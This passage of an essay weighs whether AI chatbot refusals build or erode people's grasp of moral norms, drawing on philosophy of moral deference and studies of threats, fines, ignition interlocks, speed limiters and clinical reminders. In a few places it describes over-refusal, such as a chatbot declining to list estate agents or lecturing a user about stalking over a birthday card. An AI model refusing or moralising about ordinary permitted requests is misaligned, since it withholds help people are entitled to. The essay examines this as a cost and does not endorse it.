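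Vallor doesn't claim that deskilling is inevitable. Automation also created new skills in engineering and office work, and Vallor thinks technology could similarly improve people's moral skills, although market and cultural forces weren't encouraging this in 2014. With refusals, the risk of deskilling seems greatest for people like the personnel officer who now forwards every request to an assistant, because they had a regular practice to lose.

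### Why following a verdict can be reasonable

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of following directives without weighing the reasons oneself. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. Normally, it has authority over them if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

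Suppose a new receptionist would handle 90 out of 100 callers correctly by weighing each case, and 97 by following a rule never to confirm appointments over the phone. If she follows the rule only when her own weighing agrees with it, she is back to 90. To get the benefit, she has to let the rule replace her own weighing when she decides what to do. Adding the rule to the original reasons as one more consideration wouldn't work either, because whoever wrote the rule already took those reasons into account, and she would be counting them twice.

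This is a good argument for following some rules blindly at the moment of action. The receptionist could still discuss the reasons with a colleague at lunch. So Raz and Hills can both be right, as long as people who follow a rule also get some chance to learn what it is for.

Raz also limits the argument to matters where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. Other philosophers want stricter limits. Robert Wolff held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024) contrasts this view with Raz's in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall objects that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority. For example, you might get richer by always doing what a brilliant financial adviser said, but this doesn't give the adviser a right to your obedience.

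Even on Raz's terms, AI refusals have a mixed claim to authority. A careless user may well do better by treating them as binding. But a user who needs Dana's address for a genuine court case may do worse, because the chatbot can't check what that user knows. Raz also requires an authority to act on reasons that apply to the people it directs. The norm against exposing Dana to harassment gives users such a reason, but a company's wish to avoid bad publicity doesn't, and users can't tell from a bare refusal which of the two is behind it.

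Defenders of moral testimony go further than Raz, because they think it is often fine to believe a moral verdict on trust as well as to act on it. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that people do this all the time when they ask for advice. In one of her examples, a couple want to know whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. The couple would save money if the answer were yes, so they have good reason to trust an impartial friend's judgment over their own. Thinking further might only help them rationalise the friend's advice away. Similarly, a user who badly wants to find an ex-partner may be a poor judge of whether the request is harmless.

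Sliwa thinks the troubling examples can be explained without supposing that trusting a moral verdict is wrong in itself. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer. Eleanor's case seems odd because eating meat is so controversial that she can't expect a generally reliable friend to be reliable about it. In other cases, people ask for advice so that they can blame someone else later. All of these problems can arise with non-moral questions too.

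Sliwa agrees with Vallor that moral judgement is partly a practical skill, but draws a more optimistic conclusion. She compares it to reading X-rays, where trainees improve by asking experienced colleagues about cases they are unsure of. Someone who can't tell which of her emails are rude might likewise learn by asking a friend. Trainees learn this way because they try to read the X-ray themselves, and they would learn nothing if they forwarded every image unopened. Whether AI verdicts train people or deskill them could therefore depend largely on whether people judge for themselves first.

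Another defence of moral deference appeals to the division of labour. People rely on doctors for their health and on engineers for their bridges, so perhaps they can rely on specialists for some moral questions. Howell considers but isn't satisfied by the reply that working out right and wrong is everybody's job, and that someone who defers is like a surgeon who arrives with a textbook. His character Gary, who looks up every moral question because he doubts his own competence, can answer that he never signed up for this job and is quitting. Everyone has a body too, yet nobody minds if they leave medicine to doctors. A clinic can run well if its privacy officer understands the rules deeply and its receptionists only roughly, as long as the receptionists can ask the officer about hard cases.

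### When lost understanding would matter

If a rule is good, covers the cases that come up, and someone competent maintains it, most people could forget its reasons without much practical harm. Practical harm appears when one of these conditions fails. Even when all three hold, people who forget the reasons still lose something if Hills and Howell are right that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

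Following verdicts without their reasons most often causes problems in new cases. A receptionist who has learned never to confirm appointments may post a photograph of the waiting room on the clinic's website, because no rule mentioned photographs. She needs Hills's fourth ability, drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason, to see that the photograph also reveals who is a patient. Rules and guardrails can't entirely replace this ability, because the people who wrote them didn't think of every case.

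Understanding also matters when the rule is mistaken. Raz's argument supports following a rule only while it does better than people's own judgement, and someone has to be able to notice when it stops doing so. A user has to know what privacy is for, and not just trust the refusal, to see that refusing to list estate agents is silly. Only some users need to catch such mistakes, but if none do, the people who write the rules may never hear of them.

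When nothing enforces a norm, whether people follow it depends more on whether they accept it than on whether they understand it. Holmes's bad man will get Dana's address from a search site as soon as he finds one that doesn't refuse. Someone who accepts the norm only out of tradition may hold back. But they still need some understanding to recognise that the norm applies when no refusal reminds them of it, for example when a caller casually asks where Dana lives now.

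People who want to change or keep a rule most need to know the reasons for it. Suppose a legislature is considering whether AI systems should give home addresses to people with a court order. Legislators can't settle this by citing the existing refusal, because they are deciding whether that refusal is right. Voters could leave the matter to experts, but they would then have trouble telling whether the experts were protecting the people whose addresses are requested or the companies the experts work for.

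## Laboratory experiments on threats, control and explanation

Psychologists and economists have imposed small rules on children, students and parents since at least the 1960s to see how enforcement affects them. None of the experiments below involved a chatbot. The most useful ones test what people do after the enforcement is removed.

### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children of about four at Harvard's preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well ranked each child's preferences among five toys by showing the toys two at a time and asking which one the child would rather play with. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to leave for a few minutes, and told the child to play with any toy but that one.

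In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby". He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, came back, let the child play with all the toys, and repeated the ranking. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

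The two threats led to different rankings, but no child played with the forbidden toy under either one, so counting violations alone would have missed the difference. The last row of the table comes from a later session with half of the children, in which the experimenter made no threat and took the toy with him when he left.

| What the experimenter did | Children who ranked the toy lower afterwards | No change | Children who ranked it higher |
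|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Took the toy away | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explain this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have two conflicting thoughts and try to change one of them. A child wants the toy but isn't playing with it. A severe threat is enough to justify this, but a mild one hardly is, so the mildly threatened child looks for another justification and decides that the toy isn't so good after all. Psychologists call this insufficient justification. BC Open Textbooks' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* presents the same experiment as a case of self-perception, in which children infer what they like from their own behavior.

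Taking the toy away is the closest thing in the experiment to a guardrail, because it made a violation impossible. None of the children came to like the toy less, but this doesn't show that the block made them want it more. The experimenter had drawn attention to the toy, and the children may have got bored with the other four, which would have raised its ranking anyway. Because the experiment had no unrestricted group for comparison, the result is evidence that blocking failed to teach, but not that it eroded anything.

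Other research does suggest that restriction can increase desire. *Effects of restriction on children's intake differ by child temperament* (2014) followed up an earlier finding that preschoolers choose and eat more of a food after adults briefly restrict it. Among the 37 children tested, the reaction depended on the child's temperament, how rewarding the child found the food, and how often the parents restricted food at home.

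Even the mild threat didn't teach the children what the rule was for, since the experimenter never gave a reason. They had to invent their own, and it was about the toy. Suppose the real reason had been that the tank belonged to another child. A boy who now finds tanks boring would leave this one alone without any enforcement, but he would have learned nothing about other people's property and might well take another child's fire engine the next day.

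### What happened weeks later

Half of the children received the mild threat first, so Aronson and Carlsmith could check how these children ranked the toy 45 days later, before the second threat. Five of these 11 children ranked it lower than they had originally and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had received the severe threat first, two ranked it lower and three higher. This fits the theory, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

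Jonathan Freedman's *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) tested whether children still obey a prohibition after the threat behind it is removed. He told boys that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot, added either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, someone else gave them a chance to play with the same toy without repeating the threat. Most of the boys who had been severely threatened now played with it, while about two-thirds of those who had been mildly threatened still left it alone.

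Freedman also included boys whose experimenter had stayed in the room the first time. The severity of the threat made little difference to what these boys did later. They had never had to resist the robot on their own, so they had less to justify. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* describes a similar pattern with rewards. A small incentive changed people's attitudes only if they knew about it while they were still free to refuse. If they heard about it after they had committed, larger incentives changed their attitudes more.

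If choice matters this much, the toy experiments don't transfer easily to refusals. Unlike a child who leaves the robot alone, a user who asks for Dana's address and is refused hasn't held back from anything, so has nothing to justify. Dissonance could start only afterwards, if the user knows of a search site that sells addresses and decides not to use it. A polite refusal might then act as a mild threat did, because it gives the user so little reason to stop. A clinic's assistant that controls the only route to a patient's record would be more like the experimenter who took the toy away.

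There is also some doubt about the theory itself. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) repeated a standard procedure for adults with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion. Some had a strong sense that they could decline, and others had little choice. According to the theory, those who felt free should have shifted their opinions more, since they couldn't blame the experimenter, but Vaidis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that "we did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change". People who wrote against their own opinion still ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

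*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the same data using how much choice people said they had, instead of how much the experimenters had tried to give them. On this measure, choice did matter. But people who report more choice may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) add in a reply, *When Replication Fails*, that many dissonance studies had too few participants to be reliable.

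The failed replication weakens the dissonance explanation, which is needed to generalise from 22 four-year-olds to adults using software. It doesn't refute Aronson and Carlsmith, because writing an essay is quite different from resisting a toy. Freedman's result is more useful here because it is about later behaviour and holds whether or not dissonance explains it.

### The hidden costs of control

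A threat leaves people able to disobey. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied something more like a guardrail, a minimum that people couldn't go below. Their game has two players, a "principal" (roughly, an employer) and an "agent" (a worker). The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up. If the agent gives up *x* points, the payoffs are:

- agent: 120 − *x*
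- principal: 2*x*

Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice completely open or impose a minimum, which in one version is 10 points.

If a generous agent freely gives 30 points, the principal gets 60 and the agent keeps 90. If the principal imposes the minimum and the agent takes offence and gives only 10, the principal gets 20 and the agent keeps 110. A selfish agent gives nothing if left free and 10 if controlled, so the principal gets 0 or 20. If every agent were one of these two types, controlling them would give the principal 20 points from each. Trusting them would give an average of 60 points multiplied by the share of generous agents. The principal would therefore get more from control only if fewer than a third of agents were generous.

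In the experiment, most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. With a minimum of 10, the average fell from 23 points to 17.5, so principals who imposed it generally received less. With a minimum of 20, the average was almost the same as without one, because the higher floor offset most of the lost goodwill. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

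Later experiments found a smaller effect. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) ran the game four more times and largely confirmed that agents resent control, but the resentment usually wasn't strong enough to make control a bad choice for the principal. FORRT's atlas of replications classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*. The agents' relationship with the principal also matters. Wiederhold and Riener (2016) had some people play a teamwork game before a control game. These people put in more effort overall than people who had worked alone, but control reduced their effort more sharply.

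Agents also reacted less badly when the minimum didn't single them out or when it protected something the principal already owned. When the minimum applied to both players, the negative reaction disappeared. This is encouraging for a guardrail such as the one on home addresses, which applies to every user and protects someone like Dana. But an assistant that warns someone about stalking when they want to send Dana a birthday card seems to accuse that particular user, who may feel much as the agents did.

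However, the agents could get back at the person who had distrusted them by giving that person less. A user who resents a refusal is annoyed with the AI company, but being careless with Dana's address would hurt Dana, not the company. The resentment might extend to the norm, but the game can't show that it does. The game also measures generosity while the minimum is in force, not after it is removed. And the agents had no rule whose reasons they could have understood or forgotten.

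### Fines and sanctions that ended

The best-known study of a sanction that was later removed is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), conducted in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait if they came late. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for delays of ten minutes or more at six randomly chosen centres. They removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for another four.

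The fine led parents to arrive late more often, an erosion in behaviour that continued after the fine ended. In the six centres that introduced it, average late arrivals rose from 8 a week before the fine to about 16 during it and nearly 19 afterwards. In the four centres without a fine, they fell from 10 to about 8. The difference between these changes suggests that the centres that had tried the fine ended up with about 12 more late arrivals a week than they would otherwise have had.

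It is much less clear that the fine weakened parents' understanding of the norm. On one popular reading, the fine led parents to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could pay for rather than a favour, and they continued to see it as a service after the fine ended. That would be a change in how they saw the norm. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based only on information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents remembered this after the fine ended. With this explanation, they could have known all along that it was unfair to keep a teacher waiting.

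The information explanation applies well to refusals. Someone may wonder whether asking a chatbot for a stranger's address will get them banned or reported. If they ask and get only a polite "I can't help with that", they may try more often. But the idea that a fine becomes a price applies poorly, because a refusal doesn't let people buy what is forbidden.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the result. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), in a passage quoted in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he complained that behavioural economists accepted intuitive and "sexy" findings too readily. Gneezy and Rustichini ran the study again and arranged things so that he could phone the managers himself. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), they report that lateness again rose in the centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families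 who had already often been late, so the fine seems mainly to have weakened compliance among people who followed the norm loosely before.

By contrast, in online survey experiments describing a similar day care, a fine reduced how often people said they would be late, and they returned to their original answers once it was removed. People may be poor judges of how they would act in real life, so the field results probably deserve more weight. Still, two studies of the same kind of day care in one country don't establish that fines usually backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini say that a large enough fine would presumably work.

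In a laboratory experiment reported in *Undermining Trust and Cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) tested the effects of removing a penalty. Participants faced a group dilemma in which everyone does best if all contribute to a common pot, but each person gains by keeping their own money. Some groups had a penalty for not contributing, which the researchers then removed, while others had never had one. People who had experienced the penalty trusted the rest of their group less afterwards, and where trust had been high to start with, they also cooperated less.

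Mulder and colleagues suggest that a penalty changes how people explain good behaviour. People who see everyone contribute without a penalty conclude that the others are decent, but when there is a penalty they may think the others are just avoiding it. Guardrails could therefore weaken a norm even if everyone remembers the reasons for it. A receptionist whose software blocks every leak of patient information might conclude that her colleagues keep quiet only because they have to, and then see less point in being careful when the software is down. But she would have to see her colleagues' behaviour and attribute it to the software, whereas most chatbot users see only their own conversations.

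Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018) found the opposite in *Dynamic Effects of Enforcement on Cooperation*. Pairs of people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and some pairings had a fine for not cooperating. People cooperated more after a pairing with a fine, even when the next one had none, mostly because the fine had made their earlier partners behave well and people who had been treated well treated others well in turn. So the after-effects of a sanction seem to depend partly on whether people credit good behaviour to the sanction or to one another. Neither experiment lasted long enough to create habits, so field trials in which real devices are switched off after months of use are an important check.

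### Rules as signals

A sanction usually comes with a rule, and the rule can affect behaviour on its own. Galbiati and Vertova (2008) separated the two effects in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*. They told group members that they were obliged to put at least a certain amount into a common fund, and enforced this with incentives too weak to make a selfish person contribute. When they stated a higher minimum and kept the incentives the same, people contributed more. People apparently inferred from the stated minimum what others would regard as a fair share.

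An AI refusal could work this way, but only if it states a rule, which a bare refusal doesn't. The experiment also suggests that a signal's effect is limited. Raising the stated minimum halfway through increased contributions only temporarily, and people can know how much to contribute without knowing why.

Signals can also discourage people. In *Sanctions That Signal* (2013), Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele compared sanctions that the experimenters imposed with sanctions chosen by a participant who knew how the others had behaved. If that participant chose a sanction, the others had presumably been behaving badly. Cooperative people drew this conclusion, and the sanction no longer made them contribute more. By the same logic, a chatbot that constantly warns people about stalking could teach them that stalking is common as well as wrong.

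### Reasons and bare commands

Research on parents comes closest to comparing a bare refusal with one that gives reasons. Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967), in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development*, distinguished parents who mostly use force or take away privileges from those who explain how the child's behaviour affects other people. Children whose mothers explained more tended to show more signs of an internal conscience, such as guilt about doing wrong even when nobody would find out. This is only a correlation, and the children's behaviour may partly influence how their parents discipline them, because considerate children are easier to reason with.

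In *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring* (1969), Ross Parke punished boys with a loud noise when they reached for certain attractive toys. He told some of them that the toys might break. He then left each boy alone with the toys and recorded how much the boy touched them. Boys who had heard the reason touched them less. The timing of the noise affected how much the other boys touched the toys, but it had little effect on those who had heard the reason.

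This is good evidence that even a short explanation can improve compliance when nobody is enforcing the rule, and it supports giving a reason with a refusal. The comparison is imperfect because a child has a long relationship with the adults who make the rules and can't switch to more permissive parents. An adult may also already know the reason and find the explanation patronising.

But Parke counted touches, much as Gneezy and Rustichini counted late parents. A boy who has grasped that the toys are fragile should also be careful with a china cup that nobody mentioned, and should see that it is fine to grab a toy that is about to fall off the table. These are the abilities Hills means by "understanding", and a count of touches can't show whether a boy has them or has just become more obedient.

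## Field trials in which automatic enforcement was later removed

The boys in Parke's experiment were under his rule for only a few minutes, and parents in Haifa faced a fine for twelve weeks. Researchers have also tracked people during and after months or years of automatic enforcement in their own cars or at work. Breath testers, speed limiters and computer reminders enforced the rules rather than chatbots, but much of this enforcement lasted long enough for habits to form or fade.

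### What a removal test can show

An ignition interlock keeps a car from starting when the driver has been drinking. A driver who has one may have come to accept that driving drunk is wrong, or he may be waiting for the device to be removed. A trial that removes it shows how he behaves without it.

If drivers return to their old behaviour after the device is removed, it taught them nothing lasting, but it did harm only if they now behave worse than similar drivers who never had it. If they behave better than those drivers, the device had a lasting benefit, though this could be a habit rather than a better understanding of the norm.

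The comparison group in a trial rarely gets no intervention. Courts don't send drunk drivers home without a penalty, so a trial usually compares a device with some other kind of supervision. Some people also drop out or get arrested during the trial, so groups that started out alike may differ by the time the device comes off. Measurements from the first week after removal might also reflect a short-lived effect, such as a burst of speeding that drivers had been putting off or a good habit that will be gone in a month.

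### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock requires the driver to pass a breath test to start the car and further tests on the road, so a sober friend can't simply start it for someone who has been drinking. A recorder logs every test and every attempt to get around the device. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) traces the device back to a car shown to the US Department of Transportation in 1970. Engineers then needed years to make tampering difficult, and interlocks came into wide use only in the 1990s.

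Beck, Rauch and colleagues reported the first randomised trial, with 1,387 drivers in Maryland, in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (1999). They had lost their licences after repeated alcohol offences, more than three each on average, and a medical board had judged them recovered enough to drive again. For one year, about half the drivers could drive only a car with an interlock. The others got the usual terms, which forbade driving after any alcohol and in most cases required regular visits to a probation monitor. The researchers then followed both groups for another year.

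| Period | Interlock group: drivers who reoffended | Comparison group: drivers who reoffended | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, interlock required | 17 of 698 (2.4%) | 46 of 689 (6.7%) | 0.36 |
| Year 2, requirement lifted | 24 of 681 (3.5%) | 17 of 643 (2.6%) | 1.33 |

In the first year, 17 of the 698 drivers in the interlock programme reoffended (2.4%), compared with 46 of the 689 in the comparison group (6.7%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a relative risk of about 0.36, which means drivers in the programme were about 64% less likely to reoffend.

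In the second year this advantage disappeared, and the interlock group did slightly worse. There are good reasons not to read this as erosion. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The second-year figures also leave out everyone who had already reoffended, which removed 46 of the most persistent offenders from the comparison group but only 17 from the interlock group. The interlock group therefore presumably still included some drivers whom the device had kept from reoffending in the first year. And only 12 of the 24 interlock-group drivers who reoffended in the second year had had a device removed. Nine others had signed a waiver, which was available to drivers who did not own a car and promised not to drive one without an interlock.

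Later reviews mostly agree that the benefit ends when the device is removed. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* (2004) combined the Maryland trial with ten studies that hadn't assigned drivers at random, and found no evidence of a lasting effect, although most of the studies were weak. *Effectiveness of ignition interlocks for preventing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes* (2011) added four more studies and reported that re-arrest rates after removal returned to about the level of the comparison groups. This is a clear failure to teach, but it is also some evidence against erosion, since drivers who had relied on a machine for months did no worse afterward than drivers who hadn't.

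*Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) reports a better result from a large trial. The trial repeated the Maryland experiment with 1,927 drivers and extended both the interlock period and the follow-up to two years. The interlock group's risk of reoffending was 36% lower than the comparison group's during the programme and 26% lower in the two years after it, though the second figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2% to about 44%. Still, the comparison group did worse afterwards even though probation monitors had given them breath tests and made sure they attended treatment or self-help meetings. We would expect the opposite if people learn a norm better from a human supervisor than from a machine.

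Rauch and colleagues suggest that the interlock worked by conditioning. They don't claim that it taught anyone why drunk driving is wrong. A driver who fails the breath test can't start the car, and after two years of this may stop expecting to drive home from the bar. One year may have been too short. It is odd, though, that the lasting effect appeared in the trial with laxer supervision. By then the licensing authority was hardly checking on drivers with interlocks, and even those who disconnected the device got a letter congratulating them on finishing the programme.

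In a study reported by Newswise, Voas and colleagues asked 153 convicted drivers in New York State about their drinking and driving from before their arrest until after the interlock was removed. Their rate of driving after drinking fell to 18% of its pre-arrest level between arrest and installation, and to about 8% while the device was in the car. After removal it returned to roughly 18%. Most of the drop therefore came before the interlock was installed and lasted after it was removed. The arrest probably caused that change, but a researcher who compared the drivers only with how they behaved before arrest would have credited the interlock.

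Arrest records are a crude measure of drunk driving. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person drives drunk at least 200 times for every arrest. Drivers can also borrow another car. Voas mentions a sample of New Mexico drivers with interlocks in which 76% of those re-arrested had been driving a car without one. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's evidence review *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* (2017) rated the evidence "promising" while the device is installed and "inconclusive" after removal. It also noted that people with interlocks seem to drink and drive about as much as before, but at different times. They have learned to work around the device, much as a chatbot user can learn which requests fail.

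### Adding treatment or lessons

If an interlock alone doesn't change drivers' behaviour for long, adding treatment while it is installed might. In Florida, drivers with court-ordered interlocks must enter treatment for alcohol problems after three violations, each consisting of two failed attempts within four hours to start the car after drinking. A certified counsellor then draws up an individual treatment plan, according to *Requiring treatment for interlock violators reduces re-arrest rates*, published by the American road-safety institute IIHS.

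*Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (2016) compares 640 repeat offenders who had mandatory treatment with 806 similar offenders who had interlocks but weren't required to get treatment. It reports 32% less reoffending in the treated group after the interlocks came out, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 49%. The researchers matched the groups but couldn't assign people at random, so the two may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, such as how much they wanted to stop drinking.

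Everyone in the study had an interlock, so it can't show whether the interlock itself taught drivers anything or eroded their understanding of the norm, only what treatment adds to an interlock. Treating an alcohol problem is also different from teaching the reasons for a norm. A man who gives up drinking will stop driving drunk even if he never thinks about other road users. A chatbot analogy would be helping someone get over an obsession with an ex-partner, which might well stop them from looking for the ex-partner's address without teaching them anything about privacy.

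A Dutch programme that began in 2011 came closer to teaching, because it combined at least two years with an interlock with individual feedback on drivers' breath tests and some education. WODC (2019), the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, compared participants with drivers who qualified for the programme but got only the ordinary criminal penalty because police hadn't reported them to the licensing authority as they were supposed to. After adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors, WODC estimated that 4% of participants reoffended in the two years after the programme, against 8% of similar drivers who hadn't taken part.

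A later analysis, *Long-term effectiveness of the alcohol ignition interlock programme* (2021), covered 1,676 participants and 907 comparison drivers and put the relative reduction at 54%. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program*, the psychologist Martine Blom concludes that the device and the support together produced lasting change in most groups of drivers, but not in those who had first been in trouble with the law before they were 16. Blom said in VU Amsterdam's *Alcohol interlock proves effective* (2026) that the interlock "helps drivers change their habits".

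Nobody knows how much of this came from the lessons. WODC also evaluated a course that drunk drivers took without an interlock, and estimated that it cut reoffending from 9% to 7%. An earlier evaluation of a lighter version of the course had found no demonstrable effect. This fits the idea that education contributes, but the courses and the interlock programme took different kinds of offenders, so one can't just subtract one effect from the other. Lessons might also work by helping people plan, for instance by leaving the car at home before a party, without improving their understanding of why they should. WODC also acknowledges that it couldn't rule out that the police had reasons for reporting some drivers and not others.

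### Cars that limit their speed

Speed limiters are a useful contrast because the drivers in these trials were ordinary motorists, most of whom speed sometimes. In Britain, Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, lent cars to volunteers in Leeds and Leicestershire. Each car had a map of local speed limits and could stop the driver from going much faster than the limit. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor.

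The 79 drivers in the analysis drove for one month with the system off, four months with it on, and a final month with it off again. Speeding fell when the system came on and rose when it went off. Across all the trials, drivers sped no less in the last month than in the first, although in a few individual trials some of the reduction lasted.

The automatic enforcement failed to teach drivers the norm, at least as judged by their behaviour. The trial doesn't show much about whether enforcement eroded the norm, because no comparison group drove ordinary cars for the same six months.

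Lai and colleagues also gave the drivers questionnaires, which makes their trial more informative than the interlock studies. By the end, drivers had weaker intentions to speed than at the start. After using the system, they were less likely to believe speeding would get them to their destination sooner, presumably because they had found that keeping to the limit added little time to their trips. But they were more likely to believe speeding would make them feel good.

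Drivers who now expected less benefit from speeding, and who intended to do less of it, sped about as much as before once the system no longer stopped them. They may have given the researchers polite answers, or they may have meant what they said, since intentions are a poor guide to how people drive. Before drivers had used the system, their stated intentions explained only 11% of the variation in how much they sped. Researchers who measured only speeds would have concluded that drivers' attitudes hadn't changed, while relying only on the questionnaires would have led them to expect much less speeding than there was.

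Young drivers, men and people who had intended from the start to speed needed the system most, but they overrode it more often than others did. In both Britain and Sweden, drivers overrode such systems more as they got used to them.

In Lund, Sweden, researchers equipped 284 vehicles with an accelerator pedal that pushed back when the driver reached the speed limit. A driver could still speed by pressing harder. Eriksson, Hjälmdahl and Várhelyi (2003), in *Uppföljning av effekten av aktiv gaspedal på körmönster*, followed 16 volunteers who kept the pedal for an extra year, or almost two years in total.

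| Street type and limit | Average speed before (km/h) | After 5–11 months with the pedal | After 17–23 months with the pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial road, 70 | 73.6 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Arterial road, 50 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Main street, 50 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| Main street with many pedestrians and cyclists, 50 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Central street, 30 | 29.2 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

On ordinary main streets, the drivers had returned to their original speed even though the pedal still worked. On the 50 km/h arterial roads, they had regained about two-thirds of the speed they had lost. On the other three types of street, the reduction largely lasted. Eriksson and colleagues called the results alarming and feared that drivers would come to use the pedal as a convenience when they felt like keeping to the limit. "Alarming" seems a little strong for a study of 16 volunteers with no comparison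 group over the same two years. But the results do suggest that a guardrail people can push through may lose some of its effect even while it remains in place. This is a real possibility for AI refusals that users can get around by rewording a request.

*In-vehicle speed adaptation* (Hjälmdahl, 2004), a thesis based on the larger Lund trial, reports that some drivers seemed to forget to adjust their speed to the limit when they didn't have the system's support. This looks more like erosion, and the deskilling argument predicts it, since a driver who can feel the limit through the pedal has less need to look for the signs. However, the effect wasn't statistically significant. Hjälmdahl also found a change in the opposite direction, as drivers using the pedal gave way to pedestrians more often, although the system did nothing to make them.

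Hjälmdahl concludes that a voluntary system reduces accidental speeding but not deliberate speeding. Chatbot refusals probably have much the same effect. Someone who hadn't realised that a request was a problem may drop it, but someone who wants a stranger's address badly enough will look elsewhere.

### Reminders for doctors

A computer reminder alerts a doctor that a rule applies to a patient but leaves the doctor to decide what to do. The American physician Clement McDonald tested such reminders in *Protocol-Based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-Perfectability of Man* (1976). His computer searched patients' records for events that called for action, such as a possible drug side effect, and printed a suggestion.

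McDonald used a crossover design in which every doctor worked one period with the reminders and one without, and the order varied between doctors. Doctors responded to 51% of events when they got a reminder and to 22% when they didn't.

The trial tested the effect of removing reminders by comparing doctors who had just lost them with doctors who had yet to receive any. Doctors who had already used the reminders should have responded more often without them if they had learned what to look for, or less often if they had come to depend on the reminders and stopped looking for problems themselves. McDonald found that the order of the two periods had no significant effect, but with only nine doctors, he could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

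He thought the doctors already knew what to do but failed because nobody can keep track of so much information. This is the "non-perfectability of man" in the title. A reminder helps with that problem only while it is in place. On this view, the doctors never had much to learn or lose.

Four years later, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe tested whether giving reasons would help (*Physician response to computer reminders*, 1980). They gave reminders to 26 junior doctors and five nurse practitioners at a hospital clinic in Indianapolis, and attached references to the medical literature that supported the advice. The clinicians could request copies of the articles at the clinic. McDonald and colleagues expected a doctor who disagreed with a reminder to be annoyed enough to read the article.

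The average participant again responded to more events with reminders (38.4%) than without them (19.8%). The references made no significant difference, and no participant borrowed an article during the study.

This is a warning for anyone who hopes to teach users by adding a link to a refusal. It is less of an argument against giving reasons, since a reference only tells people where they could find one. The boys in Parke's study, who did respond to a reason, heard it in a sentence as part of the rule. A chatbot could do the same by briefly saying how people misuse home addresses. Doctors who already know why a test matters also have little to gain from an article about it, whereas a user who has never thought about an old colleague's privacy might learn a lot from one sentence.

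Some of the doctors engaged with the rules without reading about them, by writing sharp replies on the printed reports. One reminder called for a yearly potassium test for every patient on certain diuretics, but some doctors thought only patients with symptoms or on the heart drug digitalis needed it. McDonald and colleagues accepted that this position was defensible. The doctors were arguing about which cases the norm covers, which is part of understanding it, and they could do so because the reminder stated a definite rule. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't give a user anything this specific to dispute.

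### Why people went back to their old behaviour

People may return to their old behaviour after enforcement ends for reasons other than never having understood the norm. The trials suggest at least three such reasons, and each has different implications for chatbots.

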